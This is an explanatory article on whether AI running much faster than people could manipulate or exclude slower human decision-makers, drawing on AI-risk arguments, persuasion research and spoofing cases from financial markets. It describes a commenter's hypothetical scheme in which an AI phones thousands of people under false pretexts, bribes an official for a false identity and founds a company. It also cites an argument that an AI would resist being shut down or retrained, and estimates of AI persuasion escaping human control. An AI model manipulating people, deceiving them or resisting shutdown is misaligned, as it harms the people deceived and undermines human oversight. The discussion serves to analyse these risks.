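# Whether faster AI could manipulate slower human decision-makers

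## What the claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write text, do sums and place orders on markets faster than any person can. Some writers on AI risk expect this gap to become very wide. They think it would be dangerous even if the systems were no wiser than people, because people would be too slow to bargain with the systems, check what they do or resist their influence. Andrew Critch's post *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* compares humans beside a very fast AI to plants.

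Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows:

1. AI systems will run much faster than people.
2. Someone that much slower cannot notice what is happening, think about it and answer in time.
3. The slower side therefore cannot protect its interests as a counterparty, meaning the other side in a deal, negotiation or dispute, able to look after itself.
4. The faster side can exploit this to manipulate the slower one.

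These steps draw on two arguments that the research group AI Impacts lists separately. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future) starts from the observation that people need time to make choices that are any better than random. If events move too fast, nobody notices problems while they are small or corrects course. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* counts speed as one of several ways AI could make better decisions than people, and adds that better decision-makers could "manipulate situations" and so make decisions that nobody had handed to them. But manipulating a situation is a much looser idea than manipulating a person, so someone could accept that AI could manipulate situations without accepting that it could manipulate people.

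The claim that AI will run faster is a forecast about capability. The claim that people cannot answer in time is mostly a forecast about capability too, but it also compares the time a person needs with the time the situation allows. The person is too slow only if the time needed is longer than the time allowed. A home buyer with fourteen days to consider an offer has the same fourteen days whether the seller's software drafted it in a second or the seller wrote it over a weekend. If the offer lapses after ten seconds, the buyer has less time, and if it comes with nine hundred pages of terms, the buyer needs more. The other side's speed matters when it has one of these effects, and otherwise it may not matter. AI Impacts compares the problem to the stopping distance of a car, where even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react.

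*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar inequality for safety work, comparing the interval between major changes in deployed AI with the time needed to assess and respond to them. It notes that the inequality alone does not show a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control, because the size of each change and the existing margin of safety also matter.

People who are too slow to react can sometimes prepare instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, notes that a controller too slow to react may need to act on predictions, and that predictions about a complex and very fast system may be poor. But some preparation does not require good predictions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that when prices move faster than people can think, stock exchanges stop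 trading at a level they set beforehand, so nobody at the exchange has to guess what the trading programs will do next.

A side that loses a race may still be able to protect itself by refusing the deal, insisting on more time, hiring a lawyer or running fast software of its own. AI Impacts lists two objections along these lines: AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them as well as the risks themselves, and people do not generally seem to lose power by possessing software far superior to them. The second objection is weaker here because it concerns software that people possess, not software used by a counterparty.

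Only the last step, manipulation, requires a motive or misuse. A fraudster or a company might instruct an AI system to manipulate people, or the system might manipulate them to serve a goal of its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes unintended effects, such as psychological dependence among users of products that developers optimised for engagement. None of these follows from speed. The first three steps could all be true of a system that never manipulates anyone, though a person facing it would still be at a disadvantage.

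### Four kinds of speed

"Faster" can refer to at least four quantities, and a finding about one need not carry over to another.

Thinking speed is how much reasoning a system completes in a given amount of clock time. Writers often express it as a multiple of human speed. If two flatmates each have an hour to review a new lease, the faster thinker might read it twice, compare it with the old lease and list six objections, while the slower one only reaches page four.

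Response delay is the clock time between receiving a message or detecting an event and responding to it. In an online auction with a fixed end, a "sniping" program enters its bid in the final second, so the other bidders have no time to raise theirs. The program does very little computation, and its advantage comes entirely from its timing.

Throughput is how much content a persuader delivers per minute, measured in words or claims. A car salesman with high throughput lists eleven selling points while the customer is still weighing the first. The customer's pace limits how much of this she absorbs, but also how much she can check.

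Parallel reach is how many people one system can deal with at the same time. A recorded sales call can ring ten thousand phones at once, but the recording plays at an ordinary speaking pace, so each person who answers has as long to think as they would with a human caller. The calls may still go out faster than officials can trace them.

A short response delay lets the faster side act first, which reduces A. High throughput can raise N by giving the slower side more to examine. Parallel reach changes neither for the person on the line, but it gives the caller many more chances to find somebody receptive. Thinking speed may not look like speed. A commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* imagines an AI that considers every sentence from several angles, and even looks things up, while the human sees only an immediate answer. The system could also wait a minute before sending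 that answer. The human would then have plenty of time but a better-prepared opponent, which is closer to facing a skilled negotiator than a quick one.

AI Impacts also includes how fast developers build new AI systems, how fast AI produces other technologies, and how fast society then changes. These processes take months or years, and their speed affects whether laws and safeguards keep up much more than it affects a single conversation or trade.

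### Persuasion, manipulation and being outpaced

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their ability to weigh reasons. Being outpaced means losing because the other side acted first.

Speed and manipulation can occur separately. A bidder who loses an auction to a sniping program has been outpaced, but nobody has changed her mind about anything. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* describes a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate, so that the firm gets through almost a year in what feels to the executive like a week. The executive could lose control of the firm without any employee lying, although in the essay the goals of the executive and the company also diverge, so speed is only part of the problem. A swindler can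 manipulate slowly, by writing to a lonely widower once a month, a little more warmly each time, and asking for money in the second year.

Research on AI does not use the words "persuasion" and "manipulation" consistently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, treats manipulation as the subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two, defining persuasion as transparent guidance and manipulation as covert influence towards hidden objectives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes an intermediate view, that the two overlap but persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates. Calling an AI "persuasive" therefore implies a favourable judgement under the narrow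 definition used by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, but not under DeepMind's broader one, which covers both honest and dishonest influence.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation either. A standard account treats it as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to norms, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs violate those norms. A belief fails its norm when it is false, attention when it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) also describes two rival families of accounts, which treat manipulation either as bypassing reason or as pressure short of coercion. Nagging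 shows why the rival accounts still have support. A teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody and hides nothing, yet people commonly count nagging as manipulation.

The encyclopedia also discusses a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation. She can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Both statements are true and report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the first. Philosophers disagree about whether she manipulates the patient if she chooses it for that reason. Some argue that she does not, because she has to put the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia responds that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this does not entitle a job applicant to shove his rival out of the door. The same question arises, over much longer text, when an AI selects true facts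 to move its reader.

On Noggle's account, manipulation involves an attempt, and it is unclear whether a computer program attempts anything. Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, requires only that a manipulator use some method of influence while disregarding whether it reveals reasons to the other person. That could fit a company that tunes a chatbot for whatever changes minds and never asks why it works, regardless of whether the chatbot has intentions.

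Speed can help a manipulator without being manipulation. Someone who hears thirty false claims in ten minutes cannot check most of them, so the deception succeeds partly because of the speed. Thirty true and relevant claims at the same rate would not be deceptive. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that they are unwelcome. It describes this as an excess of influence that still does not seem to be manipulation. Exhaustion makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because a program can keep going after a person has tired, and Michael Cholbi has observed that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

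### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually run a randomised experiment to measure how far a persuader, the one trying to change a view, moves persuadees, the people whose views are measured. Persuadees first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to a treatment group, which talks to the persuader, or to a control group, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between the two groups after treatment, measured in percentage points.

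Chatting for ten minutes and answering the same question twice may alone shift opinions slightly, so it matters what the control group does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used the same interface for both groups, and its control conversations covered subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

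In an invented example, a town is debating whether its library should open on Sundays, and 400 residents take part in an experiment. Half are randomly assigned to talk to an AI that argues for Sunday opening, and the other half to an AI that chats about recycling. Both groups start with an average agreement of 50. Afterwards, the first group averages 61 and the control group 52. The effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points rather than 11, because the control group's average rose by 2 points without hearing any argument.

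Another 400 residents would have given a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose that individual answers in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, either side of the measured difference, so it runs from 4.1 to 13.9 points. Because it excludes zero, the researchers can be fairly confident that the AI changed opinions, but much less confident about by how much.

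Testing whether speed made the difference is harder. Suppose a third group of 200 talked to the same AI with its replies slowed down, and finished at 57. The fast version would have beaten the slow one by 4 points, but the interval around that gap would run from −0.9 to 8.9, so speed might have made no difference. With 800 people in each group, the standard error would halve and the interval would shrink to roughly 1.5 to 6.5.

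A nine-point effect is an average across the residents. It could arise because all 200 moved by 9 points, or because 20 moved by 90 and the rest did not move, so it does not show what share of them changed their minds. Where the outcome is an act, such as signing a petition, researchers can compare the share of people who did it in each group, and a difference of one percentage point then represents one person in a hundred.

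The number also doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. The library's AI could have gained its 9 points with accurate visitor figures or with made-up ones. To find out which, researchers have to examine the conversations. One method is to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which gives its claim density, and then check how many were accurate.

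## The slow-motion thought experiment and its critics

Andrew Critch had been arguing for about twelve years that AI could threaten humanity when he wrote his post on slow-motion video. Listeners usually asked him for a single story of how things go wrong. When he gave them one, they thought of a way to avoid it and felt safe again. So he started opening with the difference in speed between AI and humans. He told people that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, and that digital minds might one day run that much faster than human ones. Then he stopped talking for half a minute and showed a video of people slowed down until they looked almost like a photograph.

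He asked his listeners to picture such minds making decisions all over the world for one year, which they would experience as 10 million years. People would be scattered like plants or rocks, and a machine could take them apart for fuel or carbon.

Critch had tried the plant comparison on about thirty people and shown the video to roughly half. He reported that all of them seemed more thoughtful afterward, and that those who saw the video spent much longer thinking up dangers of their own. These impressions come from his own conversations and concern how much people worried, not whether they worried about the right things. One commenter pressed him on this. An intuition pump, a thought experiment built to make a conclusion feel natural, works best on people who would not think of the objections, so the commenter wanted at least one concrete attack that speed makes possible for an AI and that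 a human could not carry out.

Another commenter checked the video, which Critch had described as slowed about 100 times. It seems to have been shot at 1,300 frames a second and played back at 50, which is a factor of 26. The train takes two minutes to stop on screen, which would be 1.2 seconds in real time at a factor of 100 and a more believable 4.6 seconds at 26. So even a 26-fold difference in speed makes people look motionless, though people who look motionless on film can still refuse to sign a contract.

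### Where the 10 million comes from

The figure is the clock rate of a computer chip, about a billion cycles a second, divided by the firing rate of a brain cell, taken as about a hundred times a second. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the same ratio among the advantages of digital hardware.

The division is correct, but it compares one tick of a chip with one firing of a brain cell, and a tick does less work. If reproducing a single firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, the speed advantage falls from 10 million times to 10,000 times. Some critics suspect the number of operations is far higher than 1,000. Others answer that operations running side by side take no extra time, so the speed depends only on the longest sequence of operations that must run one after another. Nobody knows how long that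 sequence is for human thought.

Speed is easier to calculate for language models. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from January 2024, worked it out for the chips then in use. Such a chip runs more than a billion clock cycles a second, but it takes about 100 microseconds to do one matrix multiplication (the basic step in these models) at a size that uses the hardware efficiently. A model with 100 layers does at least 200 of these in sequence for every token (a word or piece of a word). That takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second. In the discussion below the post, its author estimated this at perhaps 20 words a second, compared with one word a second for a fast typist.

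A ratio of 20 is far below 10 million, though typing speed is a poor measure of thought. The chip can also answer many other users during the same 20 milliseconds, but this increases the number of people it reaches, not the speed of each answer. The 20-millisecond figure also reflected the hardware of the time. An engineer who works on such chips replied that circuits dedicated to a single model could run it about a million times faster than a brain, using about 310,000 times as much silicon. The post's author doubted this, partly because signals take time to cross that much silicon even at the speed of light. Response delay is a separate problem. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) argues that even an assistant working at ordinary human pace, with live sound and video, needs a design with extremely low delay.

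Several of Critch's commenters found a hundredfold speed-up more plausible. One pointed out that software for outlining objects in video struggled to run at 60 frames a second on modern hardware, and another that a brain's worth of computation produces heat that has to be removed. With parts 10 million times faster, engineers could lose a factor of 100,000 to inefficient software and still achieve a hundredfold speed-up. The commenter who found 100 plausible thought that Critch's argument mostly still held at that speed.

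### What a minute is worth

Bostrom calls a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster, a speed superintelligence. He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do things that people cannot do at any speed. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces Bostrom's picture of a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement and take a nap. (Gravity is a little less generous. A cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which comes to 75 minutes at that speed.)

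The same multiplication applies to a conversation. If a person takes *t* seconds to reply, a mind running *k* times faster gets *k* × *t* seconds of thought. If the reply takes 60 seconds, a mind running 100 times faster gets 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. A mind running 10 million times faster gets 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

| Speed relative to a person | Where the figure comes from | Thinking time during a 60-second reply | What the person gets per year of the fast mind's time |
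|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Language model of early 2024 against a fast typist | 20 minutes | 18 days |
| 26 | Critch's video, as recalculated | 26 minutes | 14 days |
| 100 | Critch's commenters | 100 minutes | 3.7 days |
| 10,000 | Bostrom's teacup | 7 days | 53 minutes |
| 10 million | Transistors against brain cells | 19 years | 3 seconds |

Suppose a man is selling a boat by text message, and the buyer has an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person. While the seller types for a minute, the AI has the equivalent of 100 minutes. It could read his old adverts, learn that he is moving abroad in June, draft a dozen replies and work out how he might answer each. A careful human negotiator prepares in much the same way the evening before. None of this is dishonest, but the AI could equally use the time to choose a lie the seller can't check.

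Beyond some point, extra thinking time probably helps little, because the AI can't get much of the information it needs by thinking. If a web page takes a fifth of a second to load, an AI that opens pages one after another can open only 300 in that minute, however fast it thinks. At 10 million times human speed, each wait would amount to 23 days of thinking time. The AI could request many pages at once, but there is only so much information about the seller online. Rehearsal has the same limit, since 19 years of practice against a mistaken idea of the seller would prepare the AI poorly for the real one.

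Anders Sandberg argues in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that nobody can rationally decide faster than the relevant information arrives, and that when software interacts with people, the people become the slow step in finding its mistakes. An AI learning which arguments work on the boat seller has to wait for the seller to respond. Acting fast can even backfire, although a fast thinker can choose to act slowly. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) found that in laboratory markets where buyers and sellers were unevenly matched, fast trading programs did worse than both people and slower versions of the same programs.

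The AI could also divide its time among many people. A commenter on Critch's post imagined it talking on the phone to thousands of people at once, giving each of them full human attention. But an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human has no speed advantage over any one of them if it talks to 100 people at once, because each person gets only one minute of its thought per minute. Running 100 copies would avoid this trade-off, but then the copies would not need to be fast.

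### When control falls behind

Sandberg's paper is mostly about control. He observes that nothing would change if everything sped up equally, so what matters is relative speed. He describes a cybernetic gap, which opens when computation becomes too fast for whatever is supposed to control it, and an ethical gap, which opens when it becomes too fast for the people who are supposed to decide what it is for.

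A boat swings from side to side when the person steering reacts too late. An empire loses a province if its army arrives after the rebels have dug in. Engineers can sometimes close this kind of gap with a faster controller, and empires used to close it by giving power to local governors. The ethical gap is harder to close, because people still need as long as ever to understand a new situation and argue about it. Sandberg's starkest example is a nuclear missile, which takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a phone call between leaders, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Leaders in Islamabad and Delhi could lose control of events without anyone having tried to influence them.

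AI Impacts extends its point that people need time to choose well into an argument about human survival. It argues that events could move so fast that people play almost no part in them, and that a future people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad for them. It also lists counterarguments: AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies do, deliberate steering may not have had much to do with civilisation's survival, and predicting something as rare as humanity's destruction should require strong evidence.

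The last two objections have less force against the narrower claim about manipulation, because the boat seller does need to steer his own decision and losing a negotiation is common. Another of the listed counterarguments applies better to this claim, namely that the speed argument seems to cover a wide range of technologies, and it is unclear whether it helps identify the ones worth fearing. The telegraph and the spreadsheet each gave some people an advantage in making deals, but the other side usually soon had the same technology.

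### Held to human pace

Critch's commenters most often objected that an AI that must act through people or machinery can go only as fast as they do. Talking to someone 100 times faster produces noise, and moving a drone 100 times faster takes at least 10,000 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed.

Sandberg cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science according to which the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. Suppose that in an hour-long negotiation, one side spends 50 minutes reading, thinking and typing, and the other spends 10. If the second side became infinitely fast, the negotiation would still take 50 minutes, a speedup of 1.2 times.

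The objection that humans limit the pace of events is a good one against any plan that requires a great many people to do something quickly. It is weaker against the idea that a fast AI would be hard to bargain with. Slow human replies delay the end of the conversation, but they also give the AI more time to prepare between exchanges, so human pace is a poor guide to who will come out better off.

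Some commenters accepted the limit but thought an AI could get round it by telephoning thousands of people, each with a different pretext, and hanging up on anyone who was not receptive. It could also earn small sums online, bribe an official for a false identity, found a company and hire staff who never meet their boss. This scheme is manipulative, but it relies on lying and on reaching many people at once, and would work about as well at ordinary speed with enough copies of the AI. A sceptic in the same discussion thought that mysterious appeals from strangers would give people a chance to respond, and that revolutions have often needed someone charismatic who is there in person.

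A different reply treats human slowness itself as the threat. If people hold everything up, AI systems that bypass them have an advantage over systems that don't, and so do firms that hand more decisions to AI. Sandberg had already described how the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, which gives fast systems an incentive to deal mostly with one another and keep human contact to a minimum. People in organisations already sideline colleagues who are slow to answer. Drone pilots feel the same pressure. A pilot who stops to weigh the morality of a strike becomes the slowest part of the system, and superiors may blame the pilot for both poor performance and bad moral judgement.

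This reply supports the claim that faster AI could exclude slower humans from decisions. When a haulage firm lets software reroute its lorries without asking the dispatcher, nobody has changed the dispatcher's mind. The firm has stopped consulting him, probably because a manager judged that this would save money and could explain why. He may be much worse off, and if enough firms do the same, people in general may lose a good deal of control, but none of this requires manipulation. Critch's own analogy supports the same conclusion, since trimming a hedge involves no deception.

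There is reason to manipulate someone only while that person's agreement is needed. As people become easier to bypass, there is less reason to manipulate them, except for the few who cannot be bypassed. If the law requires a human signature for every load of chemicals, and the dispatcher now signs 400 forms a day, there is a reason to influence him and he has very little time to notice. Exclusion and manipulation could then occur together, although somebody would still have to want to mislead him.

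### Would a faster system bother to bargain?

Writers on AI risk rarely say outright that people would be too slow to be counterparties. One of Critch's commenters came close by describing a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year, roughly what a hundredfold speed gap would leave it. The slow side has a very secure room for its discussions, but the commenter doubted that the room would help much.

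A participant in an online argument about comparative advantage made the point more directly. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one gains most by concentrating on the work where its lead is largest. The participant objected that this assumes trading takes few resources, whereas a superintelligence might use more resources asking slow-thinking humans to do a job, and leaving processes idle until they answered, than doing the job itself.

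How much the wait matters depends on how much faster the AI runs than the human. At 100 times human speed, a one-minute answer takes 100 minutes of the AI's time, like a reply to an ordinary email. At 10,000 times it takes a week, and merchants managed for centuries with letters slower than that. The delay starts to look ruinous only towards 10 million times, when the answer takes 19 years. If the AI discounted the future at 5% for each year of its own time, a payment arriving with that answer would be worth about 40% of its face value (1 ÷ 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 0.40). Even then, the AI could do other things while it waited.

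Katja Grace (2023), who was the main writer of the AI Impacts speed argument, responds to the common objection that AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants would make useful trading partners. By her estimate, a million of them could live on about $3 of sugar a day and clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the pay to them. AI systems can talk to people, so she thinks the comparison fails. Her argument should also hold if AI is much faster than people, since the two could still communicate, even if slowly.

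Her critics answered that trade requires more than communication. Each side must also keep its bargains and have something useful to offer, and the stronger side must have no way to get the same thing with fewer resources. They expected the last condition to fail, because technology would eventually do anything a person can do and use fewer resources than the person. One critic noted that people can communicate with dogs up to a point, but people never bargained with wolves and instead bred them into animals that obey. These objections are serious, but they concern power and usefulness, and they would all apply to a superintelligence that thought at human speed.

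Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a detailed account of how people could remain counterparties. Under present law an AI system is its developer's property, and a developer that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist, and each side would do best by striking first. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, striking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, being struck while peaceful is worth 0, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 1.

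Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Trade then adds value for as long as peace lasts. If it adds 5 to each side's payoff in the example, peace is worth 8 and a surprise attack is still worth only 4. But attacking remains the best response to an attack, so each side also has to expect peace from the other. The contracts would have to be small and numerous, such as trading computing power for a medical discovery, because no court could enforce a single promise not to destroy each other once a breach had left nobody to sue. Speed somewhat weakens this scheme, since a very fast party could break many small contracts before a judge heard the first case.

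Fast analysis might even leave less room for manipulation. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects negotiators to find it much harder to lie about their alternatives once software can check all public information in a split second. If the boat seller invents a rival bidder, the buyer's AI may detect the lie. This protects only the side that has the software. A seller without it could still be lied to, and his own bluffs would no longer work.

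### Persuasion as a danger of its own

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) makes a case that barely depends on thinking speed. She begins with a reason for doubt, which is that evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate someone in a short meeting, because ancestors whom any stranger could talk out of their own interests would have fared badly. Her evidence fits this. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda effects she found in a research review were small, for example one or two percentage points of vote share.

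Human persuaders have limited time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigners do, and they have years of personal contact in which to do so. An AI companion or assistant could have that much contact with millions of people at once, but thinking 100 times faster would not give it more time with each person.

Barnes describes three systems that would worry her. The first is a persuader that about half of people come to trust above other sources for a few days after talking to it, even though they were warned beforehand that it may be lying. It would only need to bring them back before the effect wore off. The second is a companion that forms a bond with about half its users within months and sways them as an opinionated partner might. The third is an assistant that is right so often about things people can check that they believe it about the rest and let it filter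 their news. She gave the systems a 15%, 30% and 30% chance, respectively, of being feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called the numbers "very made-up".

She expected persuasion to be easy to train. For $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system and report their opinions afterward. But people's answers right after a chat may not match what they believe a month later, and waiting a month to ask them would slow the training.

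This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a system on customer approval will tend to get one that tells customers what they want to hear. Barnes feared that if persuasion became very effective, ideologies that spread aggressively would win out over truer ones, and groups would isolate themselves for fear of one another's AI. She guessed that this danger, excluding cases where AI systems pursue the wrong goals, was about a tenth as large as the danger from such systems. But the two overlap, and she thought that perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes in which AI escapes human control would involve society-wide persuasion.

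## Fast and slow traders in financial markets

Barnes had to guess about systems that nobody had built yet, but human traders have dealt with faster programs in financial markets since the early 2000s. Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, cite an estimate that programs accounted for more than 70% of US share trading by 2011. Many of these programs do little that resembles thinking. Their main advantage is that they respond quickly, so markets give some idea of how much that kind of speed helps by itself.

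### How a faster trader profits

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are willing to deal. Buyers post bids, sellers post offers, and the exchange shows the highest bid and the lowest offer at the top. Anyone may accept a posted price at any moment, and the trader who posted it must honor it unless she cancels first.

Suppose a dealer who works by hand posts the best prices for shares in an invented ferry company. She bids £9.98 for 500 shares and offers 500 at £10.00, and she lives on the two pence in between. If news changes what the shares are worth while her prices are still in the book, her quote is stale. A faster trader can then profit as follows:

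1. At noon the company announces a large contract, which makes the shares worth about £10.20.
2. Five milliseconds later, a program has picked out the key words and sent an order for all 500 shares at £10.00.
3. The exchange completes the trade automatically.
4. Two seconds after noon, the dealer has read the headline and clicks "cancel", but her offer has gone.
5. Other buyers raise their bids, and the program sells them the shares at £10.18, for a profit of £90.

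The dealer has sold her shares for £100 less than they were worth, but nobody deceived her. The announcement was true and she set the price herself. The program did very little computation, and a rival that responded in four milliseconds would have taken the whole £90. This helps to explain why a Chicago company spent $300 million on a fibre-optic cable to New Jersey that saved three milliseconds, an example given in *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020).

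She can protect herself by charging her customers more. If she loses £100 like this once a day and trades 10,000 shares a day, an extra penny a share covers the loss.

Fast traders also act on smaller clues than headlines. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth a little over $50,000. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were much more likely than ordinary dealers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before the price moved. The smallest possible move is worth $12.50 a contract, or $1,250 for 100 contracts. The researchers could not estimate what this trading costs everyone else because the US futures regulator closed academic access to the data.

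A market can improve in some ways even when a faster trader profits at slower traders' expense. Bao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which a program traded alongside people. If one person offered to sell at 100 and another bid 101, the program bought at 100 and sold at 101 before they could trade with each other. It kept money that one of them would otherwise have had, but markets with the program had more trades and more bids waiting in the order book.

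### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing an order that one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. In the ferry company's order book, a spoofer might offer 6,000 shares at prices from £10.03 to £10.07, where nobody is likely to accept them soon. The dealer sees what looks like many sellers, expects the price to fall and lowers both her prices by four pence. The spoofer buys the 500 shares she is offering at £9.96 and cancels his own offers. When she moves her prices back up, he sells her the same shares at £9.98, for a profit of £10.

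Spoofing is manipulation in the strict sense, because it works only while other traders are wrong about what the spoofer will do. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time. An order is a spoof if the trader places it already intending to cancel it.

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini contracts from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes what he admitted doing between 2009 and 2014 and gives separate figures for three of his methods.

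| Method | How he avoided having to sell or buy | Times used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering program | Usually five sell orders, which the program moved within about half a second to keep their distance from the best offer | 3,653 | $9.7 million |
| Back-of-queue program | Added one contract whenever someone joined him at the same price, which sent his order to the back of the queue | 758 | $1.3 million |
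| Orders for 2,000 contracts, placed by mouse | Cancelled most of them within two seconds | 802 | $1.9 million |

Sarao made about 15% of this money by clicking a mouse. A spoofer's main risk is that somebody accepts the false order, and an order for 2,000 contracts was worth more than $100 million. The programs made spoofing safer for him by reducing that risk, but he could also deceive people at human speed. He pleaded guilty to spoofing with five sell orders worth about $140 million, which he placed at 9:34 one morning and cancelled at about 11:00. Other traders had almost an hour and a half to study the orders, but they could not have learned from them that he meant to cancel.

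The US Department of Justice says that Sarao misled "other market participants", without distinguishing people from programs. Programs did so much of the trading that many of those he misled were probably programs. A program that cuts its price when sell orders pile up doesn't hold beliefs as a person does, but whoever wrote that rule assumed that most orders are genuine, and the program's owner lost money when the assumption failed. Sarao's own program took up to half a second to move an order, in a market where firms paid heavily to save milliseconds, so he was probably manipulating some programs that were much faster than his.

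He deceived officials more simply. In May 2014 he emailed the UK's financial regulator to say that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, when he had placed nearly 20,000 of them. According to National Law Review, he settled with the US futures regulator in November 2016. The settlement included a permanent trading ban, according to MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016).

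### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Sarao became famous because he had been spoofing on the day of the flash crash, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program targeted 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

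Each minute, this program tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, so 10,000 trades would lead it to try to sell 900 contracts. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. In the worst 14 seconds, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

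By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $40 to one cent. Many of the sell orders came from small investors who had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. These investors knew they might be too slow to react, but they had not planned for their orders to take effect when there were almost no buyers.

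Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price and selling their own holdings as buyers disappeared. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, defended the mutual fund's sale as a legitimate hedge that made up less than 9% of the trading volume while it was under way.

Sarao switched on his layering program about 14 times on 6 May. While it ran, his orders made up on average more than 20% of all sell orders in the book. False sell orders on that scale could well have deterred buyers when they were already scarce, and National Law Review says his conduct contributed to the crash. But he had run the same program on 4 and 5 May, and he used it thousands of times in all without a comparable collapse. The facts he admitted include no estimate of how far he moved prices on 6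 May. His spoofing therefore probably contributed to the crash, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### People and programs in the laboratory

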